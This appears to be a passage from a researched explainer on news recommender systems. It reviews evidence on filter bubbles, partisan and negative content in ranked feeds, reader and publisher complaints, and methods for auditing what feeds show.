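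In a second version, each click strengthened the reader's preference for that topic and position, and the drift was greater. That result is less informative because nothing in the simulation, such as boredom or a bad article, could weaken a preference. Zhang and colleagues also tried re-ranking the recommendations to match the mix of positions in each reader's initial clicks, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

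### News sites where little narrowed

Studies of actual news sites have found much less to worry about. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (2018), Möller, Trilling and colleagues compared several recommenders with the human editors of de Volkskrant, a Dutch newspaper. For each of 1,000 articles published in one week of September 2016, they worked out which three articles each method would have recommended from a pool of 21,973. They then measured how much the recommended articles differed in topic from the original article.

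The editors' choices had an average topic distance of 91, compared with 115 for random selection. Collaborative filtering scored 90 when it used only what other readers of the same article had read, but 116 when it used readers' full histories. The selections barely differed in how positive or subjective the articles' language was. Möller and colleagues concluded that the recommenders roughly matched the editors for diversity, and that using full histories could increase it.

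This is good evidence against the idea that personalisation always narrows the range of topics. We can learn little from it about hidden political positions, because the researchers explicitly did not study viewpoints and all the articles came from one newspaper. Their measure can also score recommendations as diverse when the reader sees that topic every day. For example, if someone who normally reads about economics opens a football report and gets three economics stories alongside it, the recommendations score as diverse because they are far from football.

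*How should we measure filter bubbles* (2023) followed real users of two western European news websites that used collaborative filtering. The variety of topics recommended to users fell slightly in the first weeks after they signed up, but the researchers found no evidence that political variety fell. Froomle, a company that builds recommenders for publishers, says that research on this subject from the same 2023 conference was its own. It apparently means this study, so the research seems to come from a company with a commercial interest in the result.

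A feed whose diversity doesn't decline may also have been narrow from the first day. Some researchers define a filter bubble as a decrease in diversity over time, while others define it by what the feed leaves out, according to a list of definitions in Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops*. A feed that under-serves a position by the same amount every week would be a filter bubble only under the second definition.

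Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), which reports experiments in Germany and the United States, notes that the evidence challenges the belief that recommenders mostly create uniform opinion environments. It treats the effect of ideological filtering on polarisation as a separate, unanswered question. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that, in an experiment run by The Washington Post, generative AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased how much shared information they consumed. Both results are encouraging, but people can read more of the same stories as one another without seeing more of the positions they dislike.

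### Why the results differ

The simulations and the news-site studies contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because they used different pools of articles. Liu and colleagues gave their recommenders equal numbers of articles from across the American political spectrum, including its extremes. De Volkskrant is a progressive paper close to the political centre, so a recommender there has few extreme articles to choose from and little partisan vocabulary to learn. The feed can't become much more one-sided than the paper itself. An aggregator or a social platform has a pool more like the simulated one.

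The algorithm also matters. In the American simulation, a recommender that compared texts showed country first conservatives too many hard-line immigration articles, while one that used collaborative filtering showed them too few. At de Volkskrant, two versions of collaborative filtering were at opposite ends of the scale for topic diversity. A finding that "personalisation" does or doesn't narrow the news is therefore hard to apply to a feed whose design is unknown.

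As a reader's click history grows, a recommender probably makes fewer mistakes about what they want, but it can also match a partisan's preferences more closely. Readers with mixed views are most likely to get the wrong articles early on, when the recommender has few clicks and must infer their preferences from other topics or other readers. Studies of new and long-standing subscribers could therefore reach different conclusions about which readers have a problem, and both could be right. A separate control for each topic might let readers correct mistakes sooner. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) examines what happens when readers get more control.

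### Do readers narrow the news themselves?

People could also end up with one-sided news because they choose it. Robertson, Green and colleagues tested this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; later version in *Nature*, 2023). Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw during two American elections, 105,327 pages in 2018 and 227,659 in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers clicked and which sites they visited overall.

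They scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

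The gap in all the news people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. Differences in search terms and demographics largely explained the small gap in results. After the researchers adjusted for search terms, strong Republicans still clicked on more right-leaning sites than independents did among people who clicked on results, but strong Democrats showed no comparable difference.

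These findings make it unlikely that Google was giving Republicans and Democrats very different news. They also show that people choose selectively even from similar results. Damian Trilling, who worked on the de Volkskrant study, says in the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* that most users don't simply accept what algorithms suggest. But he makes a partial exception for services such as TikTok, where the software responds very closely to what each user does, and findings about Google Search are weak evidence about such services.

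The comparison also can't fully separate choice from ranking. The overall figure includes visits that began on Facebook or another platform with its own recommender, so some of what looks like free choice may come from ranking elsewhere. People's search terms may reflect news that an earlier feed showed them, and their clicks on Google results depend partly on which results came first.

A small gap between Republicans' and Democrats' search results doesn't show that the results were balanced, since a search engine could rank every conservative outlet low for everyone. Robertson and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their scale doesn't mean a site is neutral, so the scores can't show whether Google favours one side.

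To measure how much ranking contributes, researchers have to change it for some randomly chosen readers and not for others, as they have done on Facebook and X. But in their survey of recommender research, Pappalardo and colleagues point out that people whose feeds stay the same are still affected by what everyone else reads and shares, so the comparison group is never entirely free of the change.

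## Does ranking change the tone of the news people see?

Two reports on a hospital closure can come from the same newspaper and take the same side but differ in tone. One is headlined "County to vote on hospital's future" and the other "Patients will die if county shuts hospital". If more readers click on the second, engagement ranking will place it higher. The calmer report then loses exposure because of its tone, even though both reports share a source and a viewpoint.

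### Does bad news get more clicks?

Some of the best evidence comes from tests in which a website shows randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. Nieman Lab describes a 2023 analysis of such tests at Upworthy, which pioneered clickbait. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

Two extra negative words would raise clicks by about 4.7%, but sorting can magnify this small effect. If two stories are otherwise tied, a recommender that sorts by predicted clicks will always put the more negative one first, and the higher position will bring it still more clicks.

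Upworthy was not a typical news site, though. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest that it depends on what readers want from the news. This is better evidence about news in general than the results from one clickbait site. A recommender trained on clicks could therefore learn to favour alarming headlines on one site and calm ones on another.

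The appeal of bad news may also be brief. In an experiment with a social media feed, *The Paradox of Negative News* found that people were more likely to engage with negative stories at first, but the effect faded after a few seconds.

Ranking on social platforms can also favour anger, because many platforms count replies and a post can draw replies by infuriating people. In 2023, X weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), says that people engage "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it", and that platforms treat both as a desire for more.

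### Feeds that match a reader's taste for bad news

Some people seek out bad news more than others. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) studied these differences using six months of data from roughly 25,000 users of SmartNews, a news app. The data include every story that appeared in a user's feed and which ones the user selected.

Clicks alone can't show whether someone prefers bad news. Suppose two people each open a set of stories, 60% of which are negative. If 40% of the first person's feed was negative, that person chose bad news more often than chance would predict. If 60% of the second person's feed was negative, that person showed no preference. A recommender that looked only at the stories they opened would treat the two alike.

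Noh and Soroka studied how much people's preference for negative news is a stable trait and how much it varies with mood and circumstances. They found lasting differences between individuals in the stories they selected, and people who tended to choose negative stories got more negative personalised feeds than people who didn't.

Personalisation can affect the tone of the news differently for each reader, so it does not necessarily make the news gloomier for everyone. A reader who avoids bad news may get a milder feed than the available articles would justify, which under-serves grim but important reports. Calm reports are under-served when the reader seeks out bad news.

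The study can't fully separate taste from habit, because feeds influence what people later choose. Noh and Soroka note that a feed can satisfy a stable taste without changing it, but could strengthen a taste that depends on context. They cite earlier survey research in which people's preferences for negative headlines correlated with their own answers three years apart. Some of the taste therefore seems durable, though the respondents had presumably been reading online news in the meantime.

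Ranking can shift both the tone and the position of the news people see on a disputed subject. *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on migration news in which several recommenders tended to favour negative articles, as well as positions that matched users' existing biases.

### Teaching a recommender to vary the tone

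In 2020 Wu and colleagues designed SentiRec, a news recommender meant to avoid repeating the tone of a reader's past clicks. It is trained to predict both clicks and whether an article's language is positive or negative. Predicting tone makes the software keep information about it when converting an article into numbers. A penalty during training steers the software towards recommending articles whose tone differs from that of the articles the reader has clicked on.

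A simple penalty of this kind could multiply the average tone of the articles a reader has clicked on by a new article's tone and the score the recommender gives it. Tone runs from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. If the reader's past clicks average −0.5, and the recommender gives a score of 0.6 to a bleak article with a tone of −0.8, the penalty is 0.24. For a cheerful article with a tone of +0.4, the product is negative, so there is no penalty. Training reduces the total of prediction errors and penalties, so the bleak article's score falls unless the clicks strongly support it.

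According to *Improving News Recommendations*, SentiRec increased the variety of tone without making the recommendations less accurate. But *End-to-end Learnable Diversity-aware News Recommendation* (2022) notes that the method compares new recommendations with past clicks, not with one another. Someone with a history of clicking gloomy stories could get ten cheerful ones in a row, which would avoid the method's penalty without varying the tone of the list.

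A reader's history is also a questionable baseline for tone. The day after an earthquake, a feed that avoided bad news because the reader had seen plenty the week before would misrepresent the day's events. Comparing the feed with the candidate pool avoids that problem. A metric called activation makes this comparison for emotional intensity.

### Opposing views at their worst

A ranked feed can also misrepresent people with opposing views without hiding their posts, by showing more of their insulting ones. Suppose that a conservative's chronological feed contains 20 posts by liberals, four of them insulting. The ranked feed also contains 20 posts by liberals, but ten of them are insulting. The share of insulting posts has risen from 20% to 50%, and the reader might reasonably conclude that liberals are mostly abusive.

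Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such changes on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, along with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether the author was hostile to the other side.

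The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
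| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the results don't suggest that engagement ranking generally shows people things they dislike. But among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed much more anger, and participants wanted them less than the chronological ones. Both timelines came from the same person's account at the same moment, so the choice of whom to follow is unlikely to explain the difference.

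The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets they might normally have scrolled past. Their politics could also have affected how hostile they found an author, but ratings by the language model GPT-4 produced similar results. The main averages combine political tweets from both sides, so they don't show exactly how much more hostile ranking made the tweets readers saw from the side they opposed.

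Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated by how much the participant said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

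Giving people what they ask for could therefore replace one kind of misrepresentation with another, in which opponents appear less often and the reader's own side can still abuse them. But the experiment may exaggerate this problem. Engagement ranking had already picked about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few polite ones from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those that weren't hostile, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

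### Do people's values match what X promotes?

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values people say they hold with the values expressed in posts that X promotes. 404 Media's article on the research, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (August 2026), opened with the broader claim that X's algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it.

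The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their algorithmic "For You" feeds and their "Following" feeds, and a language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then estimated how the values in a post from a followed account affected its chance of appearing in "For You". Posts that expressed security, tradition and conformity to rules were more likely to appear, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for others were less likely.

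The team used rank correlations to compare these results with people's own values. A correlation of +1 means the 19 values come in the same order on both lists, and −1 means the order is reversed. Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. The values that ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.150. So people mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fitted their values less well.

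| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values promoted by ranking, second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies. For Republicans it was close to zero and changed sign between the studies, so the claim that X promotes what users don't value doesn't describe their feeds well. Both groups also overestimated how well the promoted posts fitted their values, so users' impressions are an unreliable guide to this kind of bias.

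Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. Democrats may reply to posts that offend their values, and the software may then show them more such posts, prompting more replies. The direct evidence is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, and the data on individual behaviour consist of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If the percentage refers to those 961 events, that evidence includes only about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

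Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that the component that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies led people to see more of it. According to Bier, X changed the component in July 2026 to favour replies to friends' posts, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. Bier gave no data for that figure but, having run the product, was in a good position to know what the component did.

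The party gap may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers appear to have used one estimate of promotion for each value, not a separate one for each user. If X promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone, the result would suit Republicans better even if the software had learned nothing about what annoyed individual Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap might reflect more right-wing content on X or a difference in how often Democrats engage with posts they disagree with, and declined to choose between the two.

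A mismatch in values also doesn't necessarily mean that someone dislikes a post. A person who ranks tradition near the bottom of their values may still be happy to see a post about a village festival. Milli and colleagues asked people directly about anger and about what they wanted to see, so their study is better evidence that ranking favours hostile political posts.

### What posters learn from ranking

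The comparison so far has been between a ranked feed and the posts available to it, but the people who write those posts can see which ones succeed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages, so posters learn which kinds spread and the posts available to everyone gradually change. If so, ranking could seriously damage public debate even if experiments find that a ranked feed barely changes its readers' opinions.

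If Clementson is right, a chronological feed is a flawed baseline. Suppose 20% of political posts would be hostile if no platform used engagement ranking. With ranking, people learn that hostile posts get more engagement, and the figure rises to 30%. A ranked feed then selects from these posts and shows 40%. An audit comparing it with a chronological feed would find a difference of 10 percentage points, although ranking had added 20. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that the long-term effects could be larger than those they measured.

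Clementson's article is a commentary, and the evidence for each step comes from elsewhere. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research showing that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts bring likes, even when inaccurate, and that sharing them can become a habit. This supports the claim that posters respond to rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because people would also get likes in a chronological feed. Ranking plausibly strengthens the reward by showing successful posts to more people, which brings more likes.

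News organisations' posts also seem to have changed. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* describes research in which negative, highly emotional posts were the most likely to go viral and became more common over time, even among politically balanced outlets. The researcher attributes the trend to the pursuit of engagement. That is plausible, but a run of bad events or outlets copying one another could also explain it.

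Headline tests show more directly that publishers adjust their work to what readers click on, since an editor can test several headlines and keep the one that gets the most clicks. The tests also suggest that published news won't necessarily become more negative everywhere. If negative words lose clicks on a particular site, its editors will learn to avoid them.

X's change to how it treats replies offers a way to test whether posters write what ranking rewards. If they do, hostile posts should become rarer in chronological feeds too, some months after July 2026. If hostile posts become rarer only in "For You", the change has so far affected which posts people see, but not what posters write.

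## What harms do readers and publishers report?

Comparing a feed with a sensible baseline can show whether it under-serves a source, but not whether the feed bothers people, so most of the evidence on harm comes from interviews, workshops and surveys. Readers mainly report missing important news, being typecast because of a few clicks, and losing control over what they read. Publishers and journalists mainly report losing readers and losing their say in which stories come first. Some complaints have little to do with misrepresentation. For example, a reader who objects to tracking may be happy with the stories.

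### Danish readers compare their recommendations

*I must have clicked on something* (Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues, 2025) describes six workshops with 24 readers of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Participants first spent two weeks reading the tabloid's site through new accounts that recorded their behaviour. Each then spent about half an hour with an interviewer, looking at six lists of articles. Two lists came from collaborative filtering, two from matching the content of articles, and two showed the most-read articles. Afterwards, the participants compared their recommendations in groups, which people rarely get a chance to do.

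Most of the readers liked the idea of recommendations based on their own reading. They expected to spend less time searching and to see more about niche interests. But the recommendations often didn't match their interests. A woman who followed football was annoyed to get stories about FC Copenhagen, a club she disliked. A Formula 1 fan sometimes opened entertainment stories out of curiosity, though never at the office. Another reader cared about whatever might affect her own life, so she preferred news about traffic accidents to news about foreign affairs. It would be hard to predict what any of these three readers wanted from their clicks on topics alone.

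One man in the under-30s group opened an Ekstra Bladet article about a Norwegian study of gay men in long-term relationships with women. He said that for several days afterwards the site recommended little but nude pictures and stories about porn actors. This is plausible, because the article was in the paper's "sex and society" section and a new account has few other clicks to outweigh that one. However, the paper publishes a lot of erotic content, and he may have started to notice it more.

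Headlines made the problem worse. Several participants said that Ekstra Bladet's headlines often hid what a story was about. The recommender counts a click as interest even if a vague headline misled the reader into opening the story, and it gets no signal of interest from a reader who would have liked the story but was put off by the headline.

One of the lists malfunctioned and showed only automatically generated stories about house prices. Some participants realised something had gone wrong, but others looked for the cause in their own behaviour. One wondered whether they had "unconsciously clicked something", and another recalled that a neighbour had recently sold a house. A third, apparently looking at the same list, suspected the newspaper of pushing an agenda.

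Einarsson and colleagues conclude that readers come to feel partly responsible for what a site shows them, even though they can't find out how it chose the stories. The faulty list is good evidence of that feeling. It also shows that readers can give plausible but wrong explanations, since neither their clicks nor an editorial agenda caused the fault.

The workshops can't show how common these reactions are. The interviewers asked participants to explain why each article was relevant to them, and the researchers admit this probably exaggerated the importance of personal relevance. Ekstra Bladet was only a small part of the news each participant followed. One participant said they would be more nervous if serious news outlets used the same software, because they would then never learn anything new.

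### Missing news, stereotypes and control

Dutch readers had similar worries about missing news. *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam and Makhortykh, 2019) describes four focus groups in which 21 people discussed a prototype news site with a personalised section. One participant feared missing a story that was outside their usual reading but would have interested them. Another wondered whether people would become lazy if something else filtered the news for them.

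The prototype let readers adjust their recommendations, but this didn't reassure everyone. One participant called such settings an "illusion of transparency and control" that hid a business built on personal data. Another felt that somebody else was still deciding what counted as "broad" news. Most participants were less suspicious, and many liked the idea of choosing between different kinds of recommender. Participants worried about missing news, but they couldn't have experienced this on the site because its articles contained only placeholder text.

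*User perspectives on the news personalisation process* (Monzer, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) describes four focus groups with 24 German readers in July 2017. Some worried about being typecast. One woman had read a book about the Islamic State and searched for "IS". She then got a Facebook friend request from someone with an IS flag in their profile picture, and felt unable to delete whatever the platform had inferred about her. Others worried that software would keep treating them according to interests they no longer had. One participant thought that a feed could influence opinions on subjects such as refugees by showing news from only one side.

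Participants also worried about how companies used their data, but Monzer and colleagues found them more concerned about inaccurate profiles than about the amount of profiling. Some accepted trading their data for personalised news. One said companies were collecting his data anyway, so he might as well get news that interested him in return.

It isn't clear how many of these complaints were about news. Participants couldn't say which news outlets personalised their pages, and their examples were often about advertising. One woman's main example of losing control was a fashion site that kept messaging her for about eight weeks after she first tried to unsubscribe. The friend request wasn't a news recommendation either, and she couldn't know that her search had caused it. Bad experiences with advertisers may still make people distrust personalised news, but they aren't evidence of what news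 recommenders do.

### How common are the worries?

Strikovic, Blassnig and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 5,000 people in five countries in autumn 2022 for *Opportunity structures for user acceptance of news recommender systems (NRS)*. Respondents rated nine possible harms and six possible benefits of recommenders on news outlets' own sites and apps. The harms included missing important information, missing challenging viewpoints, getting a false impression of the country's mood and being wrongly stereotyped. The benefits included saving time, skipping irrelevant stories and discovering new topics and viewpoints. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

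| Country | Harms | Benefits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5.41 | 3.70 | 1.71 |
| United Kingdom | 4.92 | 4.24 | 0.68 |
| Switzerland (German-speaking) | 4.80 | 4.31 | 0.49 |
| United States | 5.06 | 4.67 | 0.39 |
| Poland | 4.78 | 4.55 | 0.23 |
| All five | 4.99 | 4.29 | 0.70 |

People in every country agreed more with the harms than with the benefits. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, which should raise both averages, so the difference between them is more informative than either average alone. Strikovic and colleagues attribute the large Dutch difference to trust in traditional media. Age may also contribute, because the samples in the other four countries had too many younger people.

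The averages measure opinions about what recommenders might do. Every statement used the word "may", as in "may make me miss out on important information", and someone can agree with that without having missed anything. Answers to the nine statements were also closely correlated, which suggests that many people apply a general attitude about recommenders to each harm. We can't tell from an average of 4.99 how many people hold any particular worry.

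Respondents who answered more questions about recommenders correctly saw more harm in them and only slightly more benefit, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the worries. These respondents may understand the risks better, or they may have read more criticism of recommenders.

The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, covers 27 countries and territories. Close to half of respondents were comfortable with sites and apps that automatically select news for them. Majorities were comfortable with automatic selection of music and online television, and comfort was highest for weather. It was lowest for social media and video feeds, at 54% among people under 35 and 38% among older people.

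Those who liked personalised news said it was more relevant and saved time. A few trusted software more than human editors, whom they considered biased, and some said personalisation found them articles they would otherwise have missed. The most familiar complaint is the opposite, that personalisation makes readers miss articles. Both can be true, since a recommender may introduce a reader to some new subjects while leaving out others.

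People who disliked personalised news had conflicting reasons. Some thought it worked badly, including an American woman who wrote that "the algorithm is always wrong about me". Others feared it worked too well and would hide important stories outside their interests. More accurate predictions might satisfy the first group but would make things worse for the second. A third group wanted to choose for themselves, so they would probably object even to excellent recommendations.

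The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) shows that more people now depend on platforms that rank what they see. Across 48 countries and territories, 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, compared with 51% who used news organisations' own sites and apps. The proportion who got news only from social media and video networks doubled from 6% in 2020 to 12%. The report gives no new figure for how comfortable people are with personalised selection.

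Only 22% trusted news on social media, compared with 37% for news overall, so how much people use these platforms is a poor guide to how satisfied they are. But low trust isn't evidence that feeds under-serve unfamiliar sources or unpopular views, because many people distrust these platforms for fear of false stories.

### Publishers lose readers

The chief executive of Reach, a large British newspaper company, told investors that visits from Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles and videos on phones, fell by 46% in the second half of 2025. Reach blamed Google for giving more space to videos and posts by ordinary users. The Reuters Institute found that overall use of Discover had grown, so a general loss of interest in Discover is unlikely to explain the fall.

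Fewer visits don't necessarily mean less exposure, however. Suppose a feed displays a publisher's stories a million times and readers click on 5% of them, producing 50,000 visits. A 46% fall leaves 27,000. The publisher would have lost exposure if the feed had cut the displays to 540,000, but not if it had displayed the stories as often as before and the click rate had fallen to 2.7%.

A loss of exposure might not count as under-serving. If a platform adds thousands of videos to the pool of items it ranks, a newspaper's share of that pool shrinks, and its share of the feed can shrink equally without any bias in the ranking. The newspaper still loses money and could reasonably object to the change in the pool, but that is different from complaining that the ranking treats its stories unfairly.

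Visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 sites also fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, quoted by the Reuters Institute. Many publishers blame the AI-written answers that Google now shows above its links. If readers get what they need from those answers, a publisher can lose visits even when its links appear as often as before.

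Platforms can also restore publishers' reach. Meta announced in 2025 that it would increase the amount of news on Facebook, and the proportion of people using Facebook for news then rose after years of decline. The Reuters Institute thinks the change probably contributed to the rise. This is a problem for publishers even when their audience is growing, because a company they don't control can change the size of that audience.

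### Journalists lose their say

Journalists also complain that their judgement counts for less. *It's just a robot that looks at numbers* (Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from interviews with nine journalists from publications in Colorado and Texas. The journalists were frustrated that stories that took a lot of work often found few readers online, while sensational ones did well. They wanted recommenders to give more weight to original reporting and local news, and editors to have some say in the selection.

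When a good story did badly, one journalist's newsroom would rewrite the headline or send alerts at different times, without knowing whether either would help. Some journalists feared that rewriting headlines to attract clicks could damage the work itself. Another described a harm that counts of displays or clicks would not show, saying that ranking made reporting harder because it gave people a distorted picture of journalists before they had met one.

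The paper's title comes from a journalist who said that nobody at Google judged the quality of reporting and that everything depended on page views. The complaint about quality is understandable, but the explanation was a guess, because the interviewees described recommenders as a black box. Some news sites also don't leave the decision entirely to software. Aftenposten, for example, places its top stories by hand.

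Nine journalists can't represent the profession, and Alaqabawy and colleagues were already arguing that journalists should have more power over recommenders. A reporter may overestimate how much readers would want a story that took months to write. The interviews are best read as complaints to investigate. To check whether sensational stories get more space, researchers would need to compare their exposure with that of other stories in the same pool.

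### Readers can't see what is missing

Readers are likely to report bad recommendations more often than missing ones, whichever does more harm. Someone who gets three irrelevant stories about house prices can see them and complain, but sees nothing unusual when the feed leaves out three important stories about a local hospital.

Readers sometimes learn that their feed left out a story when a friend mentions it or they see it on another site. The Danish workshops made omissions easier to spot by letting participants compare their lists, but this can't reveal an outlet that is missing from every list.

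Readers are also only partly aware of their own habits. One of the Dutch participants wanted to see a record of their reading because they didn't really know what they clicked on. A British woman interviewed for the Reuters Institute's research said she hadn't realised how much she relied on Instagram for news. Readers who don't know what they clicked on can't reliably tell whether a feed is based on a wrong interpretation of their clicks.

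### Why both sides can see bias in the same news

Complaints about political bias can also be misleading, because people with strong views tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their side. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated this tendency, called the hostile media effect, in a 1985 experiment at Stanford University. They showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side and would turn neutral viewers against it.

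Pro-Israeli students also counted many more unfavourable references to Israel in the reports than pro-Arab students did. On both sides, students who knew more about the subject saw more bias.

People on opposite sides of an issue could each sincerely report that the same feed is biased against them. Suppose a feed shows 20 stories about immigration, of which five favour more immigration, five favour less and ten are neutral. If partisans on each side mistake four of the neutral stories for attacks on their position, each side counts nine hostile stories and five friendly ones.

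Such complaints are therefore weak evidence of bias. Suppose 70% of a party's strong supporters would call a balanced feed biased, and 80% would say the same of a feed that really did under-serve their side. If both kinds of feed are equally likely to begin with, one supporter's complaint raises the probability of real bias only from 50% to 53%. The same caution applies to conservatives' complaints about Apple News and progressives' complaints about X.

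Complaints from both sides don't show that a feed is fair, because a feed could give one side twice as much space as the other and still annoy both. In Britain, the Reuters Institute found that people on the left were the most unhappy with coverage of immigration, but people on the right were also more dissatisfied with it than with coverage of any other topic. The hostile media effect would produce this pattern. But left- and right-leaning people often follow different outlets, so each group may have had good reason to complain about what it saw.

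### Combining what people say with what they see

Readers know best whether a recommendation annoyed them, whether they trust a feed and whether they have stopped using it. Annoyance, distrust and abandoning a feed are real harms even when the reader is wrong about the cause. Someone who gives up on a news site because they mistakenly believe it is manipulating them still loses a source of news, and the site still loses a reader.

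To support claims about what a feed leaves out, researchers need a record of what it displayed and, ideally, of the pool of stories it could have displayed. They could save both for a week, mix the displayed stories with some from the rest of the pool, and ask the reader which ones they would have wanted. If the pool contained 40 local stories, the feed displayed two, and the reader wanted 15 of the other 38, that would be much stronger evidence of missing news than agreement with a survey statement. If the reader wanted none of the 38, the feed would still have under-served local news compared with the pool, but this reader would have little reason to mind.

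It also helps if people don't know which feed a story came from. Milli and colleagues mixed ranked and chronological tweets so that participants' opinions of the algorithm could hardly affect the comparison. The hostile media effect remains, because people still judge each tweet through their own politics, but raters from both sides can judge the same items.

A publisher could use counts of displays and clicks to tell whether it lost exposure or got fewer clicks from the same exposure. To show that a feed under-served it, the publisher would also need to know which stories were available and how much space competing stories got. Usually only the platform has all of this information.

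## How do researchers find out what a feed shows?

Platforms seldom share their records, so researchers study feeds by running artificial accounts, recruiting volunteers whose browsers save what appears on the screen, and randomly changing some people's feeds. These methods record different things, and a study can go wrong by treating one kind of record as another.

### Asked for, shown and clicked

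A reader asks for news by searching, following an outlet or ticking a list of interests. The recommender displays some stories, and the reader clicks on a few of them. Under-serving is about what the recommender displays. If someone never clicks on local news, their click record looks the same whether the feed displayed thirty local stories or none.

The interests people choose are also a poor guide to what they read. In the October 2026 audit of a mobile news app, Park compared the news categories that 698 users had chosen as interests with those they clicked on. For 77% of users, the most-clicked category was among their chosen interests. But when Park randomly shuffled the lists of interests among users, the figure was still 62%, presumably because some categories are popular with nearly everyone. On average, only 23% of the categories that a user had either chosen or clicked on most were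 on both lists. The app kept only the latest version of each user's interests, which some users may have changed after clicking.

"Shown" can mean several things. An app may log posts it prepared for someone who never opened the page, and a phone may receive posts that its owner never scrolls down to. Browser software can record which posts loaded on the screen, but not whether anybody looked at them. Exposure shares for the same feed could differ a good deal depending on which of these records researchers use.

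### Scripted accounts

Researchers can use a program to operate accounts, known as scripted accounts or sock puppets. The program might have one account follow ten conservative outlets and another follow ten progressive ones, then save what each feed displays. The researcher controls everything the accounts do, so any difference between their feeds should come from the choice of outlets or from chance. Two accounts with identical histories can still get different recommendations, so careful researchers repeat each run.

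No real person behaves exactly like a scripted account. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn that findings from such accounts may not hold for human users. For example, the automated YouTube sessions that Figeac and colleagues ran in France all began with no viewing history. They are good evidence of what YouTube recommends to a newcomer, but not to someone who has used it for ten years.

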